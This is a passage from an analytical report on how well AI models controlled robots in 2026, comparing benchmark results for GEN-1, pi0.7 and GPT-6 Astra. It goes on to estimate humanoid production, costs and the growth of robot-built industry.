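GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and π0. It folded 200 boxes in a row. A robot with a success rate of exactly 99% would do that only about 13% of the time, so GEN-1's true rate may be higher. The improvement can't be due to data alone, because Generalist also changed the training methods and let the model learn from its own attempts. But the company reached 99% with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 876 million hours, so simple, repetitive jobs don't need a dataset the size of the internet. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and that some jobs would require a higher rate.

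Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tests whether a robot can learn a job it has barely seen, using ten short tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The researchers put a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second memory and did no further training. The model succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten small rounds of training, the rate rose to 83%. Those ten rounds changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that it already had most of the skill.

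The robot also improvised. After demonstrations of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it in. The researchers found nothing like the dustpan movement in the training data. This is a clear advance on RT-2, which learned no new movements from its web data. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, told Understanding Robots that people had wondered whether robot models got all their generality from the underlying language model, and that GEN-1.5 was removing that doubt. Success rates of 59% and 83% are too low for most paid work, but a robot that learns a task from one demonstration needs far less data for each new job than Goldberg's comparison suggests.

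Physical Intelligence has got similar results by training on data from mixed sources. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that combines a 4-billion-parameter language-and-image model with an 860-million-parameter part that produces the movements. It learned from recordings of many types of robot, of people and of robots' own attempts. The company found that pooling these recordings worked badly unless the model also received extra information about each one during training. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded shirts with 80% success on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. In October 2026 the company began letting customers train its latest models on their own recordings. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that the newest model needs less data to learn a job.

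π0.7 is much weaker at working out what to do. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance it had barely encountered, in 5% of attempts without guidance and 95% when a person guided it through the steps. It also can't make toast from a single command. In these tasks the robot could make the movements but couldn't plan them, and general-purpose models plan well, even those with no robot training.

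## General-purpose models controlling robots in 2026

In July 2026, general-purpose models were good at planning a robot's work but very bad at moving the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic and its rivals control of a simulated arm. The models attempted kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on the stove, from LIBERO, a widely used set of tests for robot policies. After each movement, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the hand's next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and many of the others never succeeded. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

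The models seem to have failed mainly at judging from images where objects were. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that could read the state of the scene directly from the simulator and succeeded 84.9% of the time on LIBERO. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, but bad planning can't easily explain such a large gap.

Robots with legs were harder still. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling one in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation between commands, but no model got a humanoid up off the floor. Models did much better at manipulation when they supervised a trained robot policy and could reject its proposed movements. Even then, the pair usually did worse than the policy alone, although the strongest models helped with tasks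 the policy couldn't do by itself.

### How GPT-6 Astra moves an arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. When Robocurve, an independent tester of robot models, had models put a block into a bowl, Astra succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Understanding Robots reports.

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. In these tests, Astra chooses a target for each hand from camera images, and ordinary software works out the joint movements. Astra gets no depth readings or object coordinates, so it has to estimate distances from the images. A target has seven numbers for each hand: three for position in metres, three for rotation in degrees, and one for the gripper, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Astra gives only the numbers that should change, so lowering the right hand onto a cup might take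 just a new height. If the hand can't reach the target, the arm stays still and Astra receives an error message. Otherwise the arm follows the calculated path at 25 small steps a second, and Astra then receives new images and the size of any miss, for example 20 millimetres.

An attempt ends when the simulator detects success, when Astra gives up, or when it has used its 100 replies or its allowance of movement. Astra gets no images while the arm is moving, so it can't respond to an accident until the arm stops.

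### Understanding against precision

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. DM0.5, the best of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, scored 19.34%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same software around it.

| Group of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open (a command or picture sets the goal) | 31.00% | 2.08% |
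| Generalization (standard and altered scenes) | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |

Astra outperformed specialised policies when the main difficulty was understanding the task, but did worse when it was the movement. It arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy reached 5%. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialised policy, partly because it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. In a task based on mahjong, the researchers recorded Astra choosing the right tile, but it never completed the task, while one specialised policy did so in 90% of attempts.

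Astra led by only three points overall, and that lead depended on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that another model might have come first if the test had included a couple more tasks of the kind Astra is bad at. Astra also received a written description of each task and how the simulator scored it, which the specialised policies never had. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 is more informative because both had the same descriptions. The gap between them covers more than one release, though, because Astra's predecessor was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models.

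Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra could correct itself, using eight scenes in which it normally picked up the right object. When they turned the images upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the directions of its coordinates, so that a command to move forward sent the hand back, it succeeded in four. During one of these attempts, Astra's output included a note that it had forward and back reversed. Eight scenes are too few to measure the ability, but the results suggest that Astra can learn from its own movements within an attempt.

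### Better software around the same model

Some of Astra's weakness came from the software that connected it to the robot. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, found that the path-planning program occasionally made the arm swing wildly, and Astra received no new image until the swing had finished. They stopped every movement after 0.8 seconds so that Astra could check it. They also kept all the images from earlier in the attempt, while the original software had kept only the last two sets. Then they added readings of the gripper's hold on an object and a depth estimate calculated from the ordinary camera images, and let Astra run code to work out positions.

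These changes raised the success rate from 22.5% to 43.3%, on a smaller sample of 111 attempts that covered all 42 tasks. On precision tasks, Astra's score, which includes partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 29.1, slightly above DM0.5's score in the full evaluation. Adding depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts, even though the depth estimates were often wrong by tens of centimetres. The improved system cost at least $12.53 per attempt.

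Keeping the old images also helps with memory. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on 16 kinds of simulated task that require remembering something, such as which container hides a green cube after the containers have changed places. With the whole attempt in its memory, Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, while the best specialised entry on the leaderboard scored 60.8%. People scored 90.5%, but they chose from ready-made skills that the simulator carried out for them, so the result doesn't show that Astra handles objects better than a person. One of its weakest tasks required pressing a button just as a sliding cube crossed a target. Astra succeeded 54% of the time on this task, and often failed because it touched the button by accident or pressed it too late.

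### Why one study reports 81.9%

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) tested Astra on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. It reports 81.9% on RoboDojo, nearly four times the result Zhang and colleagues published a month earlier. The October study used the same model but changed two of the conditions.

The researchers first let Astra study the benchmark's training demonstrations. For each task, it wrote a package of notes, sample movements, reference pictures and small programs that it could consult during the test. They argue that this is fair because specialised policies train on the same demonstrations. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the package raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra a single demonstration from a different layout of the same task lowered its success rate from 22.9%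 to 17.9%. Astra may have copied positions that were right only in the other layout, whereas a package built from many demonstrations can include code that adapts a movement to the scene.

The second change, allowing ten times as many steps, made the larger difference on RoboDojo. Success roughly tripled, because Astra is good at detecting failed grasps and trying again. About three-quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the normal limit succeeded when the researchers let them continue. Extra steps helped much less on long journeys through simulated buildings, where Astra lost track of its plan, and they couldn't undo accidents. In one attempt, Astra knocked over a cup and spilled liquid on the table, then stood the cup up and continued pouring.

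Neither advantage carries over well to a real robot. A new job in someone's home usually comes without demonstrations on that robot, and collecting them is expensive. Extra attempts are slow and can overheat the robot. The simulator pauses while Astra computes, so a normal RoboDojo attempt contains 8 to 76 seconds of arm movement but took 55 minutes of computation on average. With the longer limit, the average attempt took more than three hours. On real machines, one robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated attempts to grasp, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. When the gripper pressed too hard on a table, a safety system stopped the arm, and Astra couldn't restart it.

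The researchers also built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while Astra computes. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it acted about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. In another attempt, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit to a table. Most benchmarks would miss both mistakes because they pause the world and check only the final state.

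### Astra on real robots

In the October study's tests on real robots, Astra received no demonstrations and normally had an hour per attempt. The robots ranged from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm and completed 9 of 23 search tasks on a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

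These samples are small. A robot that fails 20% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding in at least 17 of 18 attempts. Astra also had more human help than the phrase "no robot training" suggests. On a robot with five-fingered hands, it failed all three of its first attempts to grasp a toy. After a person wrote instructions for positioning the fingers, it succeeded three times out of three.

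However, Astra sometimes did things that robots rarely learn from demonstrations. When it had to put a flower into a vase, the wrist camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't show the vase's mouth. Astra moved the robot's free arm until its camera showed the mouth, then put the flower in. People who teleoperate robots watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings contain few examples of moving a camera to get a better view.

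*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured more carefully which kinds of contact Astra can handle. It tested Astra on 16 household tasks, each built both on a real bench and in a matching simulation, with three attempts at each version.

| What the task requires | Examples | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to hold an object and lining it up | Hanging a hat, nesting cups | 80.0% | 66.7% |
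| Also controlling force during one continuous contact | Opening a drawer, wiping a whiteboard | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also letting go and taking hold again partway through | Unscrewing a cap, sweeping up scattered blocks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The number of successes on each task differed by at most one between the two versions. Simulation can therefore predict Astra's physical skill fairly well if the robot gets the same number of chances in both. The RoboDojo figure of 81.9% is a poor guide to how real robots will perform because it depends on long retries and paused time, which the matched tests did not allow.

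Trials on real robots can also be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues began RoboDojo's official tests on real arms but stopped because Astra kept issuing unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The Stanford kitchen demonstration is encouraging, but it does not show how often a robot under Astra's control would break something.

General-purpose models have particular trouble using humanoid hands. In November, Artificial Analysis had nine of these models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100, and the original Astra got 46.1, according to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models steered perfectly through a warehouse full of packages. But none got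 any laundry into the washing machine, and they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms without using its fingers.

### Success, time and cost

Nvidia's researchers tested two ways of using Astra on RoboLab-120, another set of simulated tasks. When Astra worked in one continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it succeeded 74.8% of the time, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The simpler method of direct control succeeded 66.3% of the time, but each success in the continuous session was almost 19 times as expensive. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, although Nvidia didn't run it. The two specialised models Nvidia did run scored 36.8% and 28.0%, but they took only milliseconds to produce each action.

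Robocurve's trials with real robot arms show how much the connecting software affects speed and cost. In the trials, Astra controlled an arm to stand three bottles upright. At first, the arm waited for a new reply from Astra after every command. Robocurve then gave Astra tools to set the arm's speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that, with the same model, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 and the cost from $164.34 to $12.72.

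| Task | Success | Person or specialised model | Time for the general-purpose model | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, direct control (simulated) | 66.3% | Best specialised model: 51.0% | 18.6 seconds per reply | $1.96 per success |
| RoboLab, continuous session (simulated) | 74.8% | Best specialised model: 51.0% | – | $36.40 per success |
| Memory tasks (simulated) | 92.1% | Person: 90.5%. Best specialised entry: 60.8% | About 3 minutes of computation | $0.39 per attempt |
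| RoboDojo with demonstrations and ten times the steps (simulated) | 81.9% | – | Over 3 hours | – |
| Three bottles, original controls (real) | 5 of 10 | Person: perhaps 10 seconds | 16.6 minutes | $164.34 per attempt |
| Three bottles, new controls (real) | 10 of 10 | Person: perhaps 10 seconds | 4 minutes | $12.72 per attempt |
| Block and covered bowl, Claude Opus 5 (real) | Completed | Specialised model: 7 seconds | 7 minutes | – |
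| Picking up and dropping an object with a humanoid (real) | 2 of 3 | – | Over an hour | – |

Ten seconds is a rough guess for how long a person would take, but a more exact figure wouldn't change the conclusion. At $20 an hour, ten seconds of labour costs about 6 cents. Astra's computation costs around 230 times as much, not counting the arm.

An employer would also want to know how many items a robot handles in an hour and how often someone has to intervene. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test of this kind. Four vision-language-action models move items from one box to another using the same robot arm, with hundreds of runs per model, and the operator doesn't know which model is running. Most of the real trials with Astra include fewer than 25 attempts at a task, so they can show that it has a skill but not that a business could rely on it.

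### OpenAI's robotics team

In November 2026, OpenAI closed its separate robotics team. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), the researchers joined the company's main research group, and the applied robotics and hardware teams moved to the part of the company that makes products. A spokeswoman said the researchers had expected at the start of the year that robot control would build on video models such as Sora, because producing realistic video requires some representation of how the physical world behaves. They changed their minds when general-purpose models, including Astra, proved directly useful for robotics.

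When OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gave the shortage of robot data as one reason. If a general-purpose model can control a robot without such data, that reason is much weaker. The company says the new arrangement will speed up its work on robots, and UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that Altman wants to show a humanoid in public for the first time in 2027.

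Money may also have played a part. Ryan notes in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" while the company sought new funding and prepared to go public. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. It had also dropped Sora, the planned basis of the robotics work, so the team needed a new direction anyway.

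Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the change means that OpenAI now considers robotics one more use of general intelligence, like programming or legal work, rather than a special problem. He still expects robots to need small specialised models, because large ones are slow and run on distant servers, so the robot would depend on a constant connection.

Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, says that robotics companies, unlike the AI laboratories, already have machines working in factories and can use the data from that work to adapt a robot to each job. Pete Florence of Generalist says it isn't clear that any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. Both men run companies that compete with OpenAI, but the evidence partly supports them. Astra is weakest at tasks that depend on contact, whereas Generalist has trained its models on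 hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings of people handling objects.

OpenAI believes in this approach strongly enough to reorganise its staff around it. The reorganisation adds little evidence that the approach will work, since the company was probably persuaded mostly by the same jump in ability that outside researchers have measured.

### The kind of merger, and the limits that may pass

When Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were current, Epoch AI expected general-purpose models to take over the reasoning in robot work, such as deciding where an object belongs. Astra also chooses the robot's movements. General-purpose models can therefore control robots directly, at least to move rigid objects when speed doesn't matter, but AI and robotics are still a long way from merging economically.

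Direct control may also not turn out to be the best design. The October study compared several arrangements on RoboDojo at the normal step limit. The specialised policy π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time and Astra alone 15.6%. When Astra set the goals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked, the success rate was 5.8%. When π0.5 proposed four movements at a time and Astra could change or reject them, it was 25.8%. Combining this kind of review with demonstrations raised the rate to 54.2%, at a cost of roughly $19 an attempt. Supervision by a general-purpose model had usually made a robot policy worse in July, but by October it could make one much better, which supports Shi's idea of a large model working with a small one.

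These robots are slow for several reasons, some easier to fix than others. Much of the delay is time spent waiting for the model's replies, and Robocurve removed three-quarters of it by changing the controls. A model can also write a program that runs without further replies. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write one that played a simulated piano with two robot hands by sending commands 20 times a second. But some robots would still be slow even if replies were instant. Astra spent about 90% of each run on the real humanoid deliberating, so without that time, an hour-long attempt would still take about six minutes. Catching a cup as it slips requires a response within a fraction of a second, which would probably have to come from a small model on the robot itself.

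Cost is likely to fall too, even though the best models are not getting cheaper per word. Astra's prices are 2.5 times those of its predecessor. The savings have to come from using fewer words and from cheaper models that match today's best. Robocurve cut its cost to a thirteenth with one set of changes, which was possible because the first version was so wasteful. If the cost of the bottle task fell tenfold each year, the computation would be as cheap as a person's labour in about two and a half years. If that took three times as long, it would still happen before 2036.

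Difficulty with physical contact is the limit least likely to disappear just because models become faster and cheaper. A robot that fails every attempt to unscrew a cap gains nothing from making ten times as many attempts. Newer models may well fix part of this, since Astra did many things in September that no general-purpose model could do in July. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 25 points more than the original Astra on the simulated humanoid and still couldn't load the washing machine. Such jobs may require better hands, touch sensors or training on robot data, which robotics companies have spent years developing.

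## From one working robot to millions

If a laboratory solved the washing-machine problem tomorrow, it would have one robot that could do laundry. Employers would buy such robots in large numbers only if each one worked for months with little help and cost less than the people it replaced. Factories would then need years to make enough of them.

### Reliability over a whole job

Small error rates add up quickly in long jobs. If a robot completes each step with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time.

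| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that notices and corrects its mistakes. If the robot corrects nine out of ten, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes the 100-step job 90% of the time. Astra's scores rose for this reason when researchers gave it more time to retry failed grasps. The errors that matter most are therefore the ones a robot can't undo, such as breaking a plate.

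How reliable a robot must be also depends on who is nearby to deal with its failures. A robot with the speed and success rate of Generalist's GEN-1 would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail on about three. If a worker takes two minutes to sort out each failure, one worker could look after up to ten of these robots, which might suit a packing plant. But a household would soon stop using a robot that got stuck every 20 minutes.

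### Wear, safety and installation

Robots also wear out. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. A joint that bends every two seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about 18 months. Tesla's managers said in October 2026 that they had nearly settled most of the mechanical and electrical design of their Optimus humanoid, but that the hands remained the hardest part because they need custom gears and have to last (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

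The robot is often the smaller part of what companies spend to deploy it. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about $20 of every $100 spent buys the machine, as Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. The other $80 pays for installation and for safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. At that ratio, halving the robot's price cuts the total by only 10%.

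Kelkar's ratio considerably lengthens the most optimistic payback estimates. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. With Kelkar's ratio, the total cost is $150,000 and payback takes 30 weeks, which is still excellent. If the robot works only one shift, five days a week, payback takes 2.4 years. If it also works at half a person's speed, payback takes almost five years, and the robot may not last that long.

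Kelkar's ratio comes from today's robots, and humanoids might avoid some of the cost because they are light. Optimus weighs about 57 kilograms and Unitree's G1 about 35. But a robot strong enough for heavy work can also hurt someone. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists safe operation without fences as one of four conditions for commercial success, along with much lower cost, better dexterity and mobility, and sustained uptime.

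### Who buys humanoids today

Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipments that year, according to Fortune (2026). The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 and expects nearly 60,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

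The two firms disagree much more about what the robots do. Counterpoint found that over 60% went to entertainment, data collection or research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The firms may use different labels. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes renting out robots for live performances as an important business, and a company that does this is arguably a commercial customer.

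Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful because it counts humanoids used for performing separately from those used for factory work. By its figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. The world makes roughly 285,000 robotic arms in the same amount of time. Epoch AI also thinks that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so the rapid growth in sales is weak evidence of demand for robot workers.

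Chinese customers account for over 85% of demand and Chinese makers for over 97% of shipments, according to Smart Analytics Global. American rules now generally block new foreign-made models of advanced robots, but models approved earlier can still enter the country.

Prices have fallen quickly too. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Some of the drop is probably due to smaller robots rather than cheaper manufacturing, because the company's main humanoid is now the child-sized G1, which sells for around $13,500. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti compared like with like, telling Hindustan Times that his laboratory bought a humanoid for around $1 million in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent one now costs about $50,000.

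### Hyundai's and Tesla's factories

Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to make 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). The Polish newspaper Parkiet reports that the current pilot line can make up to 1,000 a year. Boston Dynamics hopes to cut the assembly time of its Atlas robot from a day to about an hour in 2027. Actuators, which move the joints, make up about 70% of material costs, and Hyundai's parts company will supply them at cost.

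heise online's *Hyundai to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics in factories* gives a planned output of about 300,000 actuators a year. That is only ten for each robot, whereas a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 joints that need one, so Hyundai would have to expand this plan or buy actuators elsewhere. It does have a guaranteed customer. Hyundai and its sister company Kia have committed to putting about 50,000 of the robots in their own plants, up from the 25,000 that Hyundai announced in May for its American factories. This makes the production target more believable, but sales to the parent company won't show whether anyone else thinks the robots are worth the money.

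Tesla's plans are much larger. It began making Optimus in Fremont, California, in October 2026, after removing its old car lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Tesla wants the line to make a million robots a year eventually, and it is building another in Texas with a long-term target of 10 million. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Over a year, that rate would produce about 20 times the world's expected output for 2026. In December he still expected large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

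Tesla has published no output figure for Optimus, and its latest quarterly report leaves the robot's capacity entry blank. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the supply of the scarcest one limits production. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), Musk told analysts in July that "there is no existing supply chain" for it. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that customers outside Tesla will wait until late 2027 because the hands, durability and AI need more work. Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots for practice, which would help with the shortage of training data. Musk missed his 2025 target for Optimus, so his dates deserve less weight than Hyundai's.

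### What the learning curve predicts

Manufacturers usually get cheaper at making a product as they make more of it. The learning curve expresses this as a fixed percentage fall in price each time total output to date doubles:

price = starting price × (1 − r)^d

Here d is the number of doublings and r is the fall in cost per doubling. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses 20% for r, the figure for solar energy, and gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, so at 20% a $100,000 robot would fall to about $10,700. At 5% it would still cost $60,000, and at 40% it would cost $600, probably less than its materials. The curve therefore predicts that costs will fall more reliably than it predicts how far.

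It also doesn't give a date, which depends on how fast output doubles. Going from Counterpoint's figure of 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to 10 million a year is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Where the rate comes from | Output reaches 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids from 2022 to 2025 | 2030 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots from 2022 to 2025 | 2032 |
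| 1 year | Tesla's cars in many of its years | 2034 |
| 16 months | Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 500,000 humanoids in 2030 | 2036 |
| 3.5 years | Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 2053 |

Humanoid makers achieved the fastest rate from a tiny base and are unlikely to keep it up. A doubling every 12 to 16 months is plausible if the robots become useful workers. If they don't, sales will level off once laboratories and entertainers have enough.

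Even 10 million humanoids a year would be few compared with the number of human workers. If output doubled every year until 2034, factories would have made about 25 million in total. Working 20 hours a day, every day, at full human speed, they would do the work of roughly 90 million full-time employees. Billions of people do physical work, and 90 million is less than 5% of even two billion.

### Converting car factories

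Todd argues that output could grow much faster if car makers switched to robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. He estimates the possible output by weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of material would make 1.7 billion of them.
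3. If the factories are half as efficient at making robots, they can produce roughly a billion a year.

He thinks this might take less than five years. Without the car factories, raising production from 50,000 robots a year to a billion would take 14 years if output doubled every year.

A reader with a manufacturing background objected that final assembly rarely limits output. A car plant depends on a region of suppliers, robot joints need much finer tolerances than most car parts, and each finished robot needs calibration. He expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That seems too long given what AgiBot and Unitree have already done, but he is right that weight is the wrong measure.

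Epoch AI counted parts instead. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slow, strong one. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Companies make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Tesla's target for 2027 alone would need twice as many reducers. Todd's billion robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual production.

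Reducers must be precise to thousandths of a millimetre, but they are easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks suppliers could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with simple grippers would need fewer small gears than robots with dexterous hands.

Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if funding is unlimited, and at least two years in most Western countries, although American companies have converted car plants in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Epoch AI concludes that if demand surged at the end of 2027, annual output of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

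This estimate is better than Todd's because it counts the parts that are scarce. But it assumes robots can do most manual work by 2027, which is unlikely given that a general-purpose model can't unscrew a cap in 2026. If robots reach that level in 2030 instead, similar reasoning gives 5 to 10 million robots a year in 2033, or somewhat more if suppliers expand in the meantime.

### Robots that build robots

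Epoch AI deliberately leaves out the possibility that robots will help make more robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that this could eventually make physical production grow extremely fast. They expect this growth to begin after the software feedback loop and run more slowly, because a company can copy an AI model almost at once but needs years to make millions of robots. They describe three stages.

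| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, with AI giving advice through phones and cameras | A single rise of about tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines that make more of themselves | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold rise comes from workers becoming twice as productive, companies becoming three times as well run, and the number of manual workers doubling as office staff lose their jobs and move into manual work. To estimate the doubling time in the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American manufacturing produces each year with the value of its buildings and equipment. The ratio is about one to two, so a factory system that made only more factories would double in about two years. They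 expect round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

The argument for the third stage relies on animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone can build machines that do so. The whole analysis is presented as rough. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

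Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the second stage in more detail. He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced every worker with robots and computer chips, and assumed that the economy reinvested all its output. The modelled economy doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. A robot economy could grow this way because it could build its own workforce. In today's economy, new factories would have no one to work in them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it.

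That rate applies only once the economy consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Both calculations assume AI that can already do the physical work. Binder defends this assumption by arguing that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a simple two-part hook. These examples show that crude hands can do a lot under human control, but not that AI will control them as well, and Astra is much better at planning than at continuous contact. Binder's annual doubling is a reasonable estimate of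 what would follow full automation, but it isn't evidence that full automation will happen by 2036.

Binder also argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That depends on whether workers can switch jobs. A former packer can't quickly learn to repair the machines that make computer chips, so a shortage of specialists could slow growth much earlier.

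### Mines, magnets, energy and permits

Physical growth needs raw materials, but Binder argues that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly affect growth. This addresses the cost of materials better than the time needed to get them, because even cheap ore is unavailable until someone opens a mine. He accepts that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would then make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

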